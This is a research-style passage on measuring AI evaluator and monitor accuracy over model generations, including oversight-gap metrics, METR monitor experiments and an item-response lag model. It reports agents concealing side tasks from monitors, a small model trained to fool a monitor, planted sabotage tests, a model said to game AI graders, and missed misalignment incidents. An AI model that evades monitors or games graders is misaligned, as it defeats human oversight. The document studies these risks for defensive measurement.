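A series that tracks evaluators needs to detect much smaller changes. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If accuracy falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent pairs needed in each generation is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives 80% power. By the formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 pairs per generation. Detecting a fall to 70% requires about 290.

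If both generations of generators answer the same problems, the term in square brackets becomes *D* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *D* is the share of problems on which the evaluators are right in one generation and wrong in the other. If results in the two generations are unrelated, *D* is 35% here and the required number of problems is again 1,090. If *D* is 15%, about 460 problems are enough.

Other features of a test increase the number of pairs it needs. If 13% of the labels are wrong, as in the calculation for TASTE, a real fall from 80% to 75% appears as a fall from 72.0% to 68.4%, which is harder to detect. Pairs that share material also provide less information than independent ones. TASTE's 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. Removing those four proposals leaves 52 pairs and lowers Haiku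 4.5's score from 56% to 40% and the estimate for researchers from 77% to about 70%.

| Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% with 80% power | Pairs per generation |
|---|---|
| Independent pairs, correct labels | 1,090 |
| Same problems in both generations, results differ on 15% | 460 |
| Four pairs per problem, with a correlation of 0.2 between their results | 1,740 |
| Independent pairs, 13% of labels wrong | 2,400 |

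Rating and discussing the proposals for TASTE took researchers about 90 hours, or roughly one hour for each pair that survived the filters. At that rate, collecting expert opinions on 1,090 pairs would take over 1,000 hours per generation, and 2,400 pairs would take more than twice as long. Software tests need far less of researchers' time, so a regular series of measurements will have to rely mainly on tasks that can be checked automatically. Its value for other work depends on whether the trend on those tasks carries over.

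### The case for transfer

The work that people most want evaluators for is often the hardest to check. In its list of research problems, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for evaluator benchmarks that include tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions, like research advice". A company's strategy or a long report is hard to judge for the same reason.

The best reason to expect transfer is that skill at evaluation seems to increase with general ability. In the experiments with 15 models judging each other's answers, models that solved more problems were usually better evaluators. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Reading closely, noticing a missing control and remembering earlier results help in judging both proposals and proofs. If general ability accounts for most of the differences between evaluators, progress on mathematics and code should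 bring progress on research judgment too.

Models have clearly improved at some kinds of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well they design experiments when the result can be scored. The model being tested plans each experiment and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computation counts as having twice the expert's research taste. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

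Sherburn also found that the leading models' advantage in computation has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When the advantage is measured by final score, its growth did not accelerate, so the trend again depends on the scale.

Models reach expert-level results on TasteVal but score near chance on TASTE, which could mean that their judgment doesn't transfer to work without a clear outcome. But the gap could also come from other differences between the tests. On TasteVal, a model sees the results of its experiments and can change its plan, whereas on TASTE it gives one verdict with no feedback. TasteVal also tests how well models generate research plans, and a model that plans well may still be poor at judging other people's plans.

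### The case against transfer

Training favours checkable tasks because software can supply the reward. Baig and colleagues note that efforts to automate research mostly focus on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Evaluators could therefore improve quickly in those fields and slowly elsewhere, and a series of measurements based on code and mathematics would miss the slower improvement. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol led general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE.

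Evaluators often judge answers to checkable tasks by comparing them with their own solution or a reference answer. This method may also be unavailable on other tasks. A research proposal, for example, has no answer to compute, so the evaluator has to predict what an experiment would find and decide how much the finding would matter, and good mathematicians can be bad at both.

Training on graded tasks might even make some judgments worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's impression, supported by mostly negative user feedback, but if it is right, the model's ability at checkable tasks has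 moved ahead of its judgment. Such a model would also be harder to evaluate, because its proposals might appeal to evaluators without being any better.

### A larger test with different labels

TASTE is too small to decide between these views. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second data point, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. At 80% accuracy, its margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 8 for TASTE's 92 items.

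*SoundnessBench* found a persistent optimism bias in models' judgements of research ideas. An evaluator with this bias accepts most sound proposals but also many unsound ones. Evaluators of mathematical answers had the same weakness when they judged strong generators, which is weak evidence that at least the errors transfer between the two tasks. The causes may differ, though. A wrong solution can be convincing because its reasoning is coherent, while a proposal may win approval because it has no results yet that could count against it.

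The labels are imperfect because reviewers scored finished papers, so a low score may reflect the execution as well as the idea in the proposal. Models may also have seen the submissions and reviews in training, since ICLR publishes both. An earlier attempt, *TastyBench* (2025), used how quickly papers gathered citations as its label. Models predicted this badly, but *TastyBench* itself suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

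### A study that would test transfer

A direct test would score the same evaluators on checkable and uncheckable tasks and calculate the correlation. The scores have to be precise enough to correlate with anything. If the checkable test is very accurate, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores on the other test that comes from real differences between evaluators. On TASTE, chance could account for nearly all the variation, so the observed correlation would be close to zero even if transfer were perfect.

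Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and evaluators' real accuracy on research proposals has a standard deviation of five points. With about 100 independent pairs, half the variation in measured accuracy would be noise, so the expected correlation would be 0.5, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 30 evaluators. With 400 pairs, the expected correlation would be 0.63, and about 17 evaluators would be enough. Models from one company probably resemble each other, so more evaluators would be needed in practice. Labelling 400 pairs might take experts 400 hours, which is feasible once even if it is too much to repeat for every generation.

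The study should also control for general capability, because scores on any two tests will correlate across a mix of weak and strong models. The researchers should check whether scores on code and mathematics predict scores on proposals among models of similar capability. If they don't, a capability index would predict research judgment just as well as the series does.

Even a strong correlation would not show that evaluation keeps up equally well on both kinds of task. Evaluators could improve on both while generators' proposals become harder to judge faster than their programs do. TASTE can't detect this, because Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Researchers would need to label proposals from at least two generations of generators, have the best evaluators from each generation judge that generation's proposals, and compare the change in accuracy with the change on checkable tasks. About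 290 independent pairs from each generation could reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% if the labels were correct. Labels as uncertain as TASTE's would require more pairs.

Tasks like those in TasteVal could connect the two kinds of evidence. Evaluators and researchers would each choose between two experimental plans before anyone ran them, and the measured results would determine which plan was better. This would test research judgment without relying on opinions and show how often the researchers' preferences predicted the better result. If researchers often chose the worse plan, low agreement with them on TASTE would be weaker evidence that an evaluator has poor judgment. The main expense would be computation, since a single TasteVal run can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI models.

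## Proposals for tracking and publishing oversight measures

Companies that use AI in their own research can see how often its errors get past their checks, including on work that no benchmark covers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record this systematically. Such records would complement tests of evaluators, but companies have reasons to keep bad results private. The safety commitments that six US companies made in December 2026 don't appear to require any measure of evaluator accuracy.

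### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues study what happens as AI systems do more of the research and development (R&D) behind new AI systems. They define oversight as understanding this process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing model-written code for errors. Three further terms build on this:

- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the process needs.
- **Oversight capacity** is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.
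- **The oversight gap** is oversight demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

The gap depends on the oversight achieved because a company with good reviewers and tools may still skip reviews to save time. Chan and colleagues look only at how demand for oversight changes. They don't try to estimate its size because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety.

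The gap can widen even if AI evaluators' accuracy holds steady, because accuracy is one part of capacity. Suppose 10% of the programs a company's AI agents write contain errors, and an evaluator catches 80% of the faulty ones. If the agents write 1,000 programs in one year, 20 faulty ones get through. If they write 10,000 the next year, 200 get through, although same-generation accuracy has not changed.

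Automation could also narrow the gap. Better models may make fewer mistakes than people, and they leave detailed logs that a reviewer can search. Researchers who no longer write routine code could use that time to review it, though they might lose the close knowledge of the code that makes errors easy to notice. Chan and colleagues think the existing data can't show which effects will dominate, so they propose 14 metrics.

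| Type | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI performance on R&D tasks<br>2. Comparison of people, AI and mixed teams<br>3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch<br>4. Tests for misaligned behaviour<br>5. Gains in computing efficiency |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity<br>7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | 8. How researchers spend their time<br>9. Defects in AI-generated outputs<br>10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
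| Records of the organisation | 11. Number and performance of researchers<br>12. Uses of computing power<br>13. Computing's share of R&D spending<br>14. Actions that AI systems may take, and the approval each needs |

Metrics 3 and 9 come closest to measuring evaluators. For Metric 3, testers instruct a model to sabotage an experiment or hide a backdoor in code, then count how often the company's real oversight systems detect this. Metric 9 uses ordinary work with no planted problems.

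### Counting defects after the fact

Metric 9 is the share of AI-generated research outputs that turn out to have defects, broken down by level of review. A company would randomly sample code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how its training runs were monitored. For each output, it would record whether a person reviewed it, the kind of review and how much AI helped. It would then add any defects found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before the output went into use, or afterwards.

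Companies already learn about some oversight failures from incidents. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour. Regular records would also include the checks that worked, which would let readers calculate a failure rate.

Benchmark operators can count every error that an evaluator missed because each answer has a label. A retrospective covers real work and the whole system of models, people and software tests, but without such labels it leaves out defects that nobody finds. For example, staff at a hypothetical company review 200 complicated code changes closely and take a quick look at 800 simple ones. Later use of the code exposes half of the defects they missed, so a retrospective would leave out the other half.

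| | Close review | Quick look |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 200 | 800 |
| Changes with a defect | 60 | 40 |
| Defects found in review | 48 | 10 |
| Defects found later | 6 | 15 |
| Defects never found | 6 | 15 |
| Known defect rate | 27% | 3.1% |
| Share of known defects that review missed | 11% | 60% |
| Share of all defects that review missed | 20% | 75% |

The known defect rate is almost nine times as high after close review, because the company reserves close review for complicated changes. The share of known defects that review missed is more informative, and it correctly shows that close review works better. But this share is too low in both columns, since the company can't count defects that nobody found.

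This undercount can hide a decline. If reviewers miss a share *m* of all defects, and later use exposes a share *d* of those, then

share of known defects that review missed = md / (1 − m + md).

Under close review, reviewers miss 20% of defects (*m* = 0.2) and later use exposes half of those (*d* = 0.5), so the formula gives 11%. If a newer model's defects are subtler, reviewers might miss 40% of them and later use might expose only a tenth of those. The published figure would then fall to 6%, even though reviewers were missing twice the share of defects. Chan and colleagues recognise that the metric depends on later tests and monitoring, which may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors.

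A second, independent review of a random sample would help estimate how many defects reviewers miss. Suppose one team finds 40 defects, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's defects. If it also found 60% of all defects, there are about 50 in total, and both teams missed four. The real number is probably higher, because defects that one team misses tend to be hard for the other to find too. Planting known defects avoids this uncertainty, but the planted errors may not resemble those a model makes.

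Even a complete count of defective outputs in use would reflect both the generator's quality and the evaluator's. If 10% of outputs are defective and review misses 20% of the defects, 2% of outputs go into use with a defect. If a better generator produces 4% defective outputs but review misses half of them, the rate is still 2%, even though review has become much less reliable. A series should therefore include the share of defects missed as well as the share of outputs with defects.

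Defects in AI work are also hard to measure in practice, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper and many outputs are partly human work. Companies will define defects and reviews differently, so trends within one company are safer to interpret than differences between companies. Retrospectives come only after the faulty work is in use.

### Recommendations for companies, governments and third parties

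Chan and colleagues ask companies to track how much of their research AI does, whether it speeds up safety research as much as other research, and how it affects oversight. For oversight, they suggest starting with Metrics 7, 8 and 14. They consider Metric 9 the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

Chan and colleagues want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with published totals or averages for the whole industry. They suggest Metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13 for these systems. Third parties such as nonprofit research groups could estimate computing use and researcher numbers from public sources and design surveys and time-tracking software. Chan and colleagues also want these groups to corroborate the companies' own figures, which are otherwise hard to verify.

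The reasons for confidentiality vary by metric. Computing records reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors, and records of major decisions reveal its strategy. Time tracking raises privacy concerns among employees. A detailed list of the attacks that a monitor missed could help someone repeat them. Industry-wide figures reduce some of these risks because they don't reveal any one company's position.

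The list for governments omits Metric 9, although Chan and colleagues rate it as no more sensitive than Metric 10, which is included. Metric 9 seems a good candidate for the list because defect rates could embarrass a company, and few companies would publish them voluntarily.

### METR's measurements of automated monitors

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has worked on a closely related question. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, METR says it aims to establish "scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors". A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a quantity such as a model's size or capability. An automated monitor is an evaluator that watches an AI agent for forbidden behaviour.

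METR hopes to find out how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the model it watches, since weaker monitors are cheaper to run. In its early experiments, models that could complete longer tasks were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. A scaling law would show which of these abilities grows faster, much as the separate slopes in the proposed equation would for evaluators and generators.

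METR has since published results from a larger experiment. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents worked on an assigned task while also attempting a different one, and another model, the monitor, reviewed their actions. METR plotted detection accuracy against the relative strength of agent and monitor. Its monitoring researchers then began to study whether AI systems can tamper with evaluations.

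Repeating this experiment with each generation of models would produce the kind of series this field lacks. However, the series would cover only concealment, and evaluators have to detect other problems too. An agent that hides a task leaves different evidence from one that makes an honest mistake in a proof, so a monitor could improve at detecting one and not the other.

### Existing publications that could carry a series

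Company risk reports already have a suitable place to publish oversight measures. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring, and an earlier Anthropic risk document has a section with the same heading. If the company ran a comparable test for each report and included the old results, these sections would form a series of measurements.

Companies publish system cards with new models, which is the right time to report oversight measures because a new generator has just become available. Chan and colleagues note that several companies already use system cards to report tests for misaligned behaviour. But a company has little reason to include a rival's evaluator in its own system card, even if that evaluator is the best available.

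Outside organisations could compare companies. METR plans regular risk assessments of the whole industry, and a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The UK's AISI has asked for new evaluator benchmarks and has tested monitors on a METR dataset. As a government body, it could also be well placed to receive confidential results. Epoch AI maintains the capability index that a series would need, and it could test publicly available models as evaluators without asking any company for access.

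Legal disclosure requirements are another possible route to publishing oversight measures. Chan and colleagues point out that California requires large AI developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers could support these descriptions with measurements, although describing a method does not itself provide them.

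### Selective reporting and training on the test

Chan and colleagues expect companies to share good results and suspect that weak ones could go unreported. Even accurate figures can mislead if a company chooses which to publish. If an evaluator's true accuracy is 80% and a company tries six prompts that make no real difference, each on a separate set of 200 pairs, the best of the six scores will average about 83.6% through luck alone. A company that tried one prompt on last year's model and six on this year's would then report progress even if accuracy had not changed. Whoever runs a series of measurements can prevent this by fixing the prompts in advance and publishing every result.

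Companies can also be selective in how they word their results. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

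The choice of analysis can matter even more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate, based on a capability index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times that rate. These estimates describe the pace of progress, but measuring an evaluation lag requires similar choices about dates, models and thresholds.

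Publishing a test tempts developers to train evaluators on it, which adds deliberate contamination to the accidental kind. Singh and colleagues found that evaluators tend to do better on questions they trained on, even when the answers are new. Generators can also learn to defeat a particular evaluator. METR found that a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o when trained directly against that monitor. The operator of a series should therefore keep the current questions and the exact evaluator prompts private until it replaces them.

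### What Anthropic withheld in autumn 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much evidence can remain hidden from the public even when an outside group sees it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. However, it had left out of the public version of its own report some examples that led the reviewers to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

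A second METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, had much more access. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

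METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR and Anthropic interpreted some of the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

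Redaction is sometimes reasonable. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and judged its redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Outside review can also lead to changes. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions applies only weakly to a series about evaluators, because an accuracy figure or a lag in months reveals little about how to train a better model. Companies would have a stronger case for withholding the details of particular failures.

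*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The redactions support the point about authority, but METR did publish conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own. The objection matters more for internal monitors and unreleased models, which outsiders can test only with the company's consent, than for public models, which anyone can test.

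### The December 2026 commitments on auditors

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force on dates for a set of safety commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists two deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to set up its own safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should adopt minimum standards for these controls, and it will try to have independent board members check whether it is following the accord.

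The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that under the original September accord, company boards would also review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). His account does not mention publishing the reports.

The White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls for controls to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. It doesn't mention the accuracy of AI evaluators. If a company relies on an AI monitor for this, the control is only as good as the monitor, so an auditor could reasonably ask what share of violations it misses. The minimum standards due in January could require companies to measure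 that share on their newest models, but the quoted wording does not.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks that producing evidence is more urgent than auditing claims. A measured miss rate would provide new evidence, and an auditor could check it by repeating the test.

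The task force may offer a channel for some of this information. In October, it told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reports resemble Metric 10, and companies could submit defect records the same way if the government asked for them.

### Public, delayed or confidential release

Cotra gives three arguments for publishing evidence. Competitors can copy safety methods that work, since public documents are the main way they learn about each other's practices. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast development, can form their own views. Readers can also judge whether the investigators did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to choose lenient investigators. The drawbacks are that developers can train on whatever is public and that companies may refuse access if they expect embarrassing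 results. Cotra accepts that limited staff and trade secrets make full publication impossible, and METR itself did not publish the prompts and code it used in one recent investigation.

Delayed release protects a test while it is in use. The operator publishes the questions, answers and labels once it has replaced them, and outsiders can then look for errors. However, problems become known late. METR's November review concerned models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If new generators arrive every six months and results follow six months after each release, every published figure will describe a generation that companies have already replaced. Delay therefore suits test questions better than the main results.

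Companies can share information confidentially that they would never publish, such as defects in their own research or attacks that their monitors miss. The public then has to trust whoever receives it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report on Anthropic. Sharing it with Congress would at least give the report readers other than the company and its reviewers.

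Publishing an industry-wide average can keep each company's figure private, but it can also hide the worst result. If five companies' monitors catch 90% of violations and a sixth company's catch 60%, the average is 85%. Publishing the lowest figure beside the average would reveal the problem without naming the company. If only two companies report, the average doesn't keep their figures private, because each can work out the other's.

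The three forms of release suit different information. An independent organisation could publish evaluators' scores on public models immediately, because it doesn't need companies' permission, and release the test questions after retiring them. Companies could give defect records and records of internal monitors' failures to a government institute or an auditor, with the average and lowest figures made public. The public scores would still exclude the newest internal models, which may be the hardest generators to evaluate.

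## A lag measure worked through over four model generations

Researchers have tried most of the methods needed to measure evaluation lag, but nobody has combined them. In an invented example with four model generations, evaluators' accuracy on old answers rises from 82% to 96% over 18 months, but by the end the evaluators are six months behind the newest generator.

### How existing studies made the four choices

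| Case | Whose answers | Source of labels | Evaluators | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Two models from 2024, never replaced | Answer keys and software tests | New ones tested as they appear | Consistent accuracy |
| CodeJudgeBench | Seven models from 2025 | Software tests | 26, at one date | Accuracy averaged over both orders |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models on the same problems | Known final answers | The same 15, unchanged | True positive and true negative rates |
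| Singh and colleagues | A weaker and a stronger group on the same questions | Known final answers | Three, both unchanged and retrained | Differences in consistent accuracy |
| Jain | Each model's own eight attempts | Integer answers | Mostly the generator itself | Share of headroom recovered |
| Li | 35 coding agents on the same problems | Software tests, rechecked by a model | Three, unchanged | Share of failed patches accepted |
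| LeanPRM | Proofs by Claude models | Lean | Four, at one date | Share of proofs with every step judged correctly |
| FutureEval | Bots and professionals, each season | Events | None | Forecast score per question |
| TASTE | Claude Opus 4.6 | Researchers' opinions | 19, at one date | Share of labels matched |
| Defect records (Chan and colleagues) | A company's current AI output | Defects found in review or later | Whatever the company uses | Share of outputs with defects |

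The cases are most alike in how they get labels. Most use a source that settles correctness without an expert reading each answer. TASTE is the main exception, and its results are the least certain. The three studies that gave several generators the same problems all found that evaluators nobody had updated made more mistakes on stronger generators' answers.

The three sources differ most on the evaluators. JudgeBench scores cover evaluators from 2024 to 2026, but only on answers from 2024. Li used many generators but kept the same three evaluators. Singh and colleagues updated both generators and evaluators, though they used strength instead of release dates.

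The scales differ too much to compare scores across rows. A score of 60% is well above guessing on JudgeBench, where guessing earns about 25%, but close to guessing on CodeJudgeBench, where it earns 50%. None of the results is in months.

### Skill minus difficulty

Schools and testing companies have a similar problem when students of different ability take tests of different difficulty. Their usual solution is item response theory, which places ability and difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. For evaluators, the corresponding equation is

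log-odds of a correct verdict = evaluator's skill − difficulty of the generator's answers,

where a verdict on a response pair is correct if the evaluator picks the right answer in both orders. Converted to a percentage,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(skill − difficulty))).

As on a capability index, the zero point is arbitrary. Here the first generator's answers have a difficulty of zero.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is a close precedent from education. The researchers had 17 open models grade students' short answers to science questions. They treated the models as test-takers and each student answer as an item that a model graded either correctly or incorrectly. To check that the estimates were stable, they split the student answers into two halves and estimated each model's skill from each half.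 The two sets of estimates had a correlation of over 0.99. When they instead split the models into two groups and estimated each answer's difficulty from each group, the correlation was only 0.79.

Difficulty was harder to estimate because 17 graders provide little information about any single answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same shortage of test-takers in AI evaluation generally. The shortage affects a lag measure less, because the measure requires only the average difficulty of each generator's answers, which is estimated from hundreds of pairs.

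Suppose new generators appear at months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and their answers have difficulties of 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. The best evaluators available at those dates have skills of 1.5, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.3. When the second evaluator judges the second generator, the log-odds of a correct judgment are 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3, so the evaluator's accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)), or 79%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

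| Evaluator (skill) | Month 0 generator (0) | Month 6 generator (0.8) | Month 12 generator (1.6) | Month 18 generator (2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 (1.5) | **82%** | 67% | 48% | 29% |
| Month 6 (2.1) | 89% | **79%** | 62% | 43% |
| Month 12 (2.7) | 94% | 87% | **75%** | 57% |
| Month 18 (3.3) | 96% | 92% | 85% | **71%** |

Accuracy rises from 82% to 96% down the first column, which is what a benchmark would measure if its answers never changed. Across the first row, it falls from 82% to 29%, barely above guessing, which is what a company would get if it never replaced its evaluator. Same-generation accuracy, shown on the bold diagonal, falls from 82% to 71%.

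### From accuracy to months

Measuring evaluation lag requires a standard, which here is the initial same-generation accuracy of 82%, or log-odds of 1.5. An evaluator meets the standard for a generator if its skill exceeds the difficulty of that generator's answers by at least 1.5.

The second generator's answers have a difficulty of 0.8, so an evaluator needs a skill of 2.3. The best evaluator at month 6 has 2.1, which is 0.2 too low. Skill grows by 0.6 every six months, or 0.1 a month, so evaluators reach 2.3 two months later. The other generators work the same way:

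| Generator | Skill needed | Skill at its release | Shortfall | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 months |
| Month 6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2 months |
| Month 12 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 4 months |
| Month 18 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6 months |

In general,

lag = (log-odds of the standard − log-odds of same-generation accuracy) / monthly growth in skill.

The top of this fraction comes from a refreshed set, and the bottom comes from testing old and new evaluators on the same answers.

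Months are also easier to interpret than skill scores. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that skill and difficulty scores have no meaning in themselves, and relates them to the time people need for a task, while the lag relates them to calendar time. Doubling every score would leave the lag unchanged, because both the top and the bottom of the fraction would double.

The formula assumes that skill grows steadily, but evaluator skill rises only when a new evaluator is released. In the example, the first evaluator to exceed a skill of 2.3 is released at month 12, so users of the second generator wait six months. Users of the third also wait six months, until month 18. Measured from actual releases, the lag would be 0, 6 and 6 months, which looks like one jump followed by stability, although evaluation falls further behind with every generation. A series should include both the smoothed lag and the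 release date of the first evaluator that met the standard. The smoothed and actual lags will be closer if several companies release evaluators at different times.

### Other standards and other speeds

| Assumption | Lag for the four generators, in months |
|---|---|
| Standard of 82%, skill growing 0.1 a month | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Standard of 75% | −4, −2, 0, 2 |
| Standard of 90% | 7, 9, 11, 13 |
| Skill growing 0.15 a month | 0, −0.7, −1.3, −2 |
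| Skill growing 0.08 a month | 0, 4, 8, 12 |

Changing the standard shifts every lag by the same amount. The log-odds of 90% are 2.2, which is 0.7 above the original standard, so evaluators need seven more months for each generation. At 75%, the first two lags are negative because evaluators would have met the standard before the generator came out. An operator who chose the standard after seeing the data could report that evaluation was ahead or far behind. Choosing it in advance and publishing two or three standards would prevent this. The choice doesn't affect the trend, since the lag grows by two months per generation under all three standards.

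The pace of evaluator progress does change the trend. Difficulty grows by 0.8 every six months, or 0.133 a month. For each month that passes, the lag changes by

(monthly growth in difficulty / monthly growth in skill) − 1,

which is 0.133 / 0.1 − 1, or a third of a month. If skill grew by 0.133 a month, the lag would stay at zero. At 0.15, same-generation accuracy would rise from 82% to 86%, and at 0.08 it would fall to 63%. The difference between 0.08 and 0.15 would be hard to notice in any one release, but after 18 months it separates a lag of a year from a lead of two months.

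### Checking whether the model fits

Under the model, moving from one generator to another lowers every evaluator's log-odds by the same amount, which is 0.8 for the step from the first generator to the second in the example. CodeJudgeBench shows that real evaluators can depart from this. From programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the log-odds of a correct verdict fell by similar amounts for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.26) and Claude 4 Sonnet (1.14) as evaluators, but by noticeably more for QwQ-32B (1.55). These are only three evaluators, and the two sets of programs may answer different problems.

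Cong and colleagues found larger departures when they sorted student answers into five groups by difficulty. On the hardest group in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B still graded 16.6% correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B graded only 2.1% correctly. Models that declined more steeply in one dataset also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.84, so the steepness seems to be a lasting trait of each model. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, evaluators' accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65% even as their own problem-solving ability increased. This suggests another problem, because a single number for skill can't describe an evaluator that improves on medium problems but not on hard ones.

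Researchers could give each evaluator its own slope, but this would require more data. They could also find the lag without the model, by reading down a column until accuracy passes 82%. For the third generator, accuracy is 75% at month 12 and 85% at month 18, and a straight line between the unrounded values crosses the 82% standard 4.2 months after release. The same method gives 2.3 months for the second generator, and both results are close to the model's estimates of 4 and 2. The fourth generator's column never reaches 82%, so its lag of 6 months is a forecast that depends entirely on the model and on skill continuing to grow at the same pace.

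### Linking rounds with anchor items

The table requires every evaluator to judge every generator's answers. Over several years that becomes impossible, because companies withdraw old models and old problems leak into training data. Educational testers have dealt with changing tests and changing test-takers for most of a century. *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) explains that the SAT, a US college admissions test, had a new version at every national test date so that nobody could learn the questions in advance. The versions differed slightly in difficulty, but the scores still had to be comparable.

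Anchor items are questions that appear in two versions of a test. Suppose spring and autumn students take different versions and both groups average 60%. On the 20 anchor questions, the spring students average 50% and the autumn students 60%. The autumn students are stronger, so their version must have been harder, and 60% on it should earn a higher final score.

A series about evaluators can use retained response pairs as anchors. If researchers analyse two rounds separately, each analysis has its own zero point, and possibly its own unit. Cook and Eignor give an example in which 20 shared items have an average difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first analysis, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. Matching the two averages and the two standard deviations gives

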